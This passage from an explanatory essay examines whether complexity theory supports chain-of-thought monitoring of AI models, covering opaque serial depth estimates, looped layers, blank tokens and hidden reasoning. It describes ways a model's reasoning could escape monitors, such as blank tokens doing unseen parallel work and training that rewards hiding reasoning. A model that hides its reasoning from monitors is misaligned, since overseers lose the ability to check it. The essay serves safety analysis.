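The first two steps describe how standard transformers work and hold whether or not the conjecture is true. The third step depends on the conjecture or something like it, because a task that people solve in many steps may also have a shallow solution, as division does. The fourth step does not involve circuits.

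Korbak and colleagues also write that a chain of thought makes a transformer "strictly more powerful", citing the 2024 paper by Li, Liu and colleagues. For the log-precision models in that paper, this claim is equivalent to the non-uniform conjecture. The unconditional results described earlier apply only to more restricted models.

### Opaque serial depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) quantifies this idea as opaque serial depth, the largest number of operations a model can perform in sequence before its computation has to go through something people can read. The paper treats all the forward passes together as one large circuit, whose gates perform simple operations on one or two numbers, such as adding or multiplying them. The depth is the length of the longest path from one readable point, normally a token,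 to the next. If several circuits compute the same function, the shallowest one of polynomial size is used.

A small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output has a depth of 9. The first hidden layer contributes 2, for a multiplication and an activation function. The second contributes 4, because each neuron must also add four numbers, which takes two rounds of adding in pairs. The output contributes 3, for a multiplication and two rounds of adding.

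Sums over many numbers also account for most of the depth of a transformer. For a standard one with L layers, vectors of d numbers and a text of S tokens, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give the approximation

L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

With 80 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, this is 80 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 6,880. Doubling the length of the text adds only 80.

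Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated depths from 4,490 for Google's small Gemma 3 1B model to 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B. They also wrote a program that gives quicker but looser estimates. It gave 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, but only 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 11 billion of its 91 billion parameters for each token. They take this as a sign that mixture-of-experts models probably have less depth than models that use all their parameters for every token.

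All these figures are upper bounds, because nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest circuit. They also depend on the type of gate. If a gate can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, as Sheffield and colleagues assume, the 26 layers of Gemma 3 1B have a depth of at most 1,922. By their count, no open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000.

Other architectures can have far greater depth. The table applies the rules from both papers to the 80-layer example:

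| How the model reasons | Longest path without readable text | Depth in the example |
|---|---|---|
| It writes tokens | One forward pass | 6,880 |
| It runs all its layers four times before each token | Four forward passes | 27,520 |
| It feeds its last vectors back in as input 1,000 times, without writing tokens | 1,000 forward passes | 6.9 million |
| It keeps an unreadable memory from one conversation to the next | Everything that led to the memory | No fixed limit |

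An ordinary recurrent network can add depth with every token it reads, because each state depends on the one before. Mamba adds much less, because its states can be computed in parallel, with depth that grows only logarithmically with the number of tokens. Kimi-K3, an open-weight model with a related kind of layer, has noticeably more depth per layer than standard transformers, which Sheffield and colleagues find somewhat concerning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also has more depth per layer, but they attribute this to a flaw in the measure, which counts every step in long chains of trivial arithmetic.

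The depth calculated for a model depends on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma drafts many tokens at once and revises them in repeated steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives it a depth of up to 608,016, which is 28.6 times the figure for the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If the information passed between steps counts as readable, the depth falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times the Gemma 4 figure.

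### Where the measure relies on the conjecture

If TC0 contained P, constant-depth threshold circuits could replace all polynomial-size circuits, including the one for a model that reasons in hidden vectors for 1,000 steps. The replacement, if built from two-input gates, would have a depth proportional to the logarithm of its size, however many steps the original took. The definition uses the depth of the shallowest circuit, so it would no longer give hidden reasoning a much greater depth than a single forward pass.

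Brown-Cohen and colleagues anticipate such problems and suggest that, for practical decisions, it may be prudent to consider only circuits that experts judge natural. Sheffield and colleagues instead limit the circuit to 10^26 gates. They say this loose limit is harmless because complexity theorists doubt that modest extra width can save much depth in general. That belief is stronger than the conjecture, which concerns only constant depth.

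The measure describes the model, but the safety argument also depends on how much depth a dangerous task requires. Complexity theory offers almost no help with this. Nobody has proved that any problem in P needs circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows faster than log n. Such a proof would show that NC1 does not contain P. For a million input bits, log n is about 20, and no theorem comes close to showing that a practical task of this size needs a depth of 6,880.

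Brown-Cohen and colleagues point to planning in Markov decision processes, which is hard under standard assumptions. In such a process, an agent repeatedly chooses an action, and chance partly determines what happens next. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding the best plan is P-complete. If the conjecture is true, no transformer of fixed depth can solve every such problem in one pass. This is about the closest complexity theory comes to supporting the third step of the argument. But the result concerns the hardest cases of unlimited size, and a particular harmful plan may be short or follow a familiar pattern.

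By Liu and colleagues' rule of thumb, a task is serial if each step follows easily from the previous ones but skipping steps is difficult. Only the second condition separates serial tasks from others, and nobody can check it by inspection. Computing the parity of a bit string one bit at a time also takes a sequence of easy steps, yet a circuit of threshold gates can compute it in two layers.

Even for a task that needs great depth, the argument guarantees only a little text. If a task required a depth of one million, the example model would have to write at least 145 tokens, about a paragraph, because the computation between one token and the next has a depth of at most 6,880. Models usually write far more than the argument requires.

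### What the text means

Complexity theory does not assign meanings to symbols. Renaming every word in a model's vocabulary would not change the depth of its circuits, so no lower bound on depth can show that the words have their usual meaning. Korbak and colleagues accept this. They expect people to understand the text because models learn to write by imitating people.

Training can weaken that reason. Sheffield and colleagues count tokens as readable if the model first learned them from human-readable material, gained no new symbols later, and was not modified to treat them as another kind of data. They chose this rule so that developers can calculate the depth before they train a model. Further training by trial and error does not change the classification, even if the text becomes illegible, so a low depth does not guarantee that people can follow what the finished model writes.

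*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways monitoring can fail. The text may leave out information the monitor needs, it may contain the information in a form that is hard to understand, or the monitor may draw the wrong conclusion from clear text. A model's need to write down some of its computation helps only with missing information, and only in part. For example, a model that has to multiply a long list of permutations may need to write down intermediate products, but these don't reveal what the result is for.

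Researchers can measure these properties directly. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores written reasoning separately for legibility and coverage (how much of the relevant reasoning it contains). Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cite experiments from 2025 in which models could do a task only by reasoning in writing, and struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor. These experiments are better evidence for the fourth step than any theorem about circuits, but they apply only to the models and monitors tested.

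### Harm that needs little serial depth

Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. They think harms that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection probably do, but note that some dangerous actions need hardly any reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with important tasks. The conjecture is irrelevant to such actions, because the model can choose them within one forward pass. Sheffield and colleagues similarly restrict their case to what they call serially-loaded tasks. They argue that a model can consider many strategies in parallel, but that developing one probably takes several rounds of revision.

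The amount of reasoning that fits into one pass is also growing. Models have become much better at answering immediately, as the tests described earlier show, while the depth of open-weight models has risen only slowly. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, gives this improvement as one of several reasons why the company can rely less and less on monitoring chains of thought. A fixed depth limits the number of serial steps, but a better-trained model can do more with each one.

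*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) calls for testing what a model can do without its chain of thought. Developers would have to establish that the model cannot cause a catastrophe through single forward passes alone. A proof of the conjecture would not show this, because it would not apply to any particular task at a particular input length.

### Looped layers and hidden reasoning

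Architectures that reason for longer without writing could undermine the argument's first step. In September 2026, *The Information* reported, citing an anonymous source, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra repeats some of its layers. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Pachocki did not deny this, but replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) reports that several experts worried less about Astra than about the precedent, which could lead other companies to build models whose reasoning is entirely hidden.

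The conjecture does not help in judging the effect of doubling a model's depth. A model that repeats its layers a fixed number of times still has constant depth, so constant-depth threshold circuits can still simulate it. The theorem about P-complete tasks therefore applies whether the layers repeat four times or four million. It stops applying when the number of hidden steps grows with the length of the input, as it can in models that feed their vectors back in instead of writing tokens.

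The effect of doubling the depth depends on the task. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for multiplying permutations can handle lists about a million times as long with 160 layers as with 80. For the cellular automaton Rule 110, doubling the layers only doubles the number of rounds, because the only known shortcut computes a few rounds per layer. Nobody knows whether a dangerous plan is more like multiplying permutations or running Rule 110.

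OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sheffield and colleagues consider it plausible that Astra is two or three times as deep as OpenAI's earlier models and that the added depth contributed to the difficulty, but the cause is unclear.

### Blank tokens

Blank tokens let a model do more parallel computation without leaving any text for a monitor to read, but they barely increase its serial depth. By the formula above, adding 300 of them to a prompt of 1,000 tokens adds one gate to the depth of each layer.

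In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau and colleagues tested whether transformers can use this. They trained small models on a related task and on a version of 3SUM, in which the model must decide whether three entries in a list add up to zero modulo 10. With a row of dots before the answer, the models solved problems that they could not solve when answering immediately. Blank tokens suit 3SUM because a model can check different pairs of entries at different tokens in parallel, and a list of 12 entries contains 66 pairs.

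The models were hard to train, and the training examples had to split the task into parts that could run in parallel. When Pfau and colleagues instead combined dots with written chains whose later steps depended on earlier results, the dots did not help on lists of 12 or 14 entries. This result fits the theory that blank tokens add no serial steps, but it does not test the conjecture, because 3SUM is in TC0.

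Large language models of that time mostly gained nothing from blank tokens, but newer ones benefit from them. *Reading Between the Dots* reports that blank tokens raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 61 to 70 per cent on two-step questions about the position of a letter. The tokens helped only if they came after the question. Attention draws only on earlier tokens, so the model cannot use blank tokens before the question to work on it.

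Monitoring can therefore miss parallel work, no matter how legible the rest of the text is. If the uniform conjecture is false, monitoring could also miss all the serial work, because blank tokens could then replace a chain of thought.

### If somebody refuted the conjecture

Refuting the conjecture would show that for any long computation, there is a shallow circuit that can replace it. Whether this weakens the safety argument would depend on the size of that circuit. A refutation would not change any existing model's depth, the way information moves through it, or its test results.

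A model with a trillion parameters performs about 2 × 10^12 operations per token, so writing 1,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10^15 operations. If a refutation showed how to flatten any computation of s operations into a shallow one of s² operations, with all hidden constants equal to 1, the flattened computation would take 4 × 10^30 operations. The model would need 2 × 10^18 blank tokens to do this in one pass, and the circuit would be far above Sheffield and colleagues' limit of 10^26 gates.

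1,000 blank tokens would be enough if flattening kept the number of operations about the same, the flattened circuit fit within the model's depth, and training found the right weights. The model would then no longer need to write its reasoning down, and monitoring would depend on its tendency to do so anyway. Korbak and colleagues regard this tendency as useful but "not generally robust", since future training may give models an incentive to hide their reasoning.
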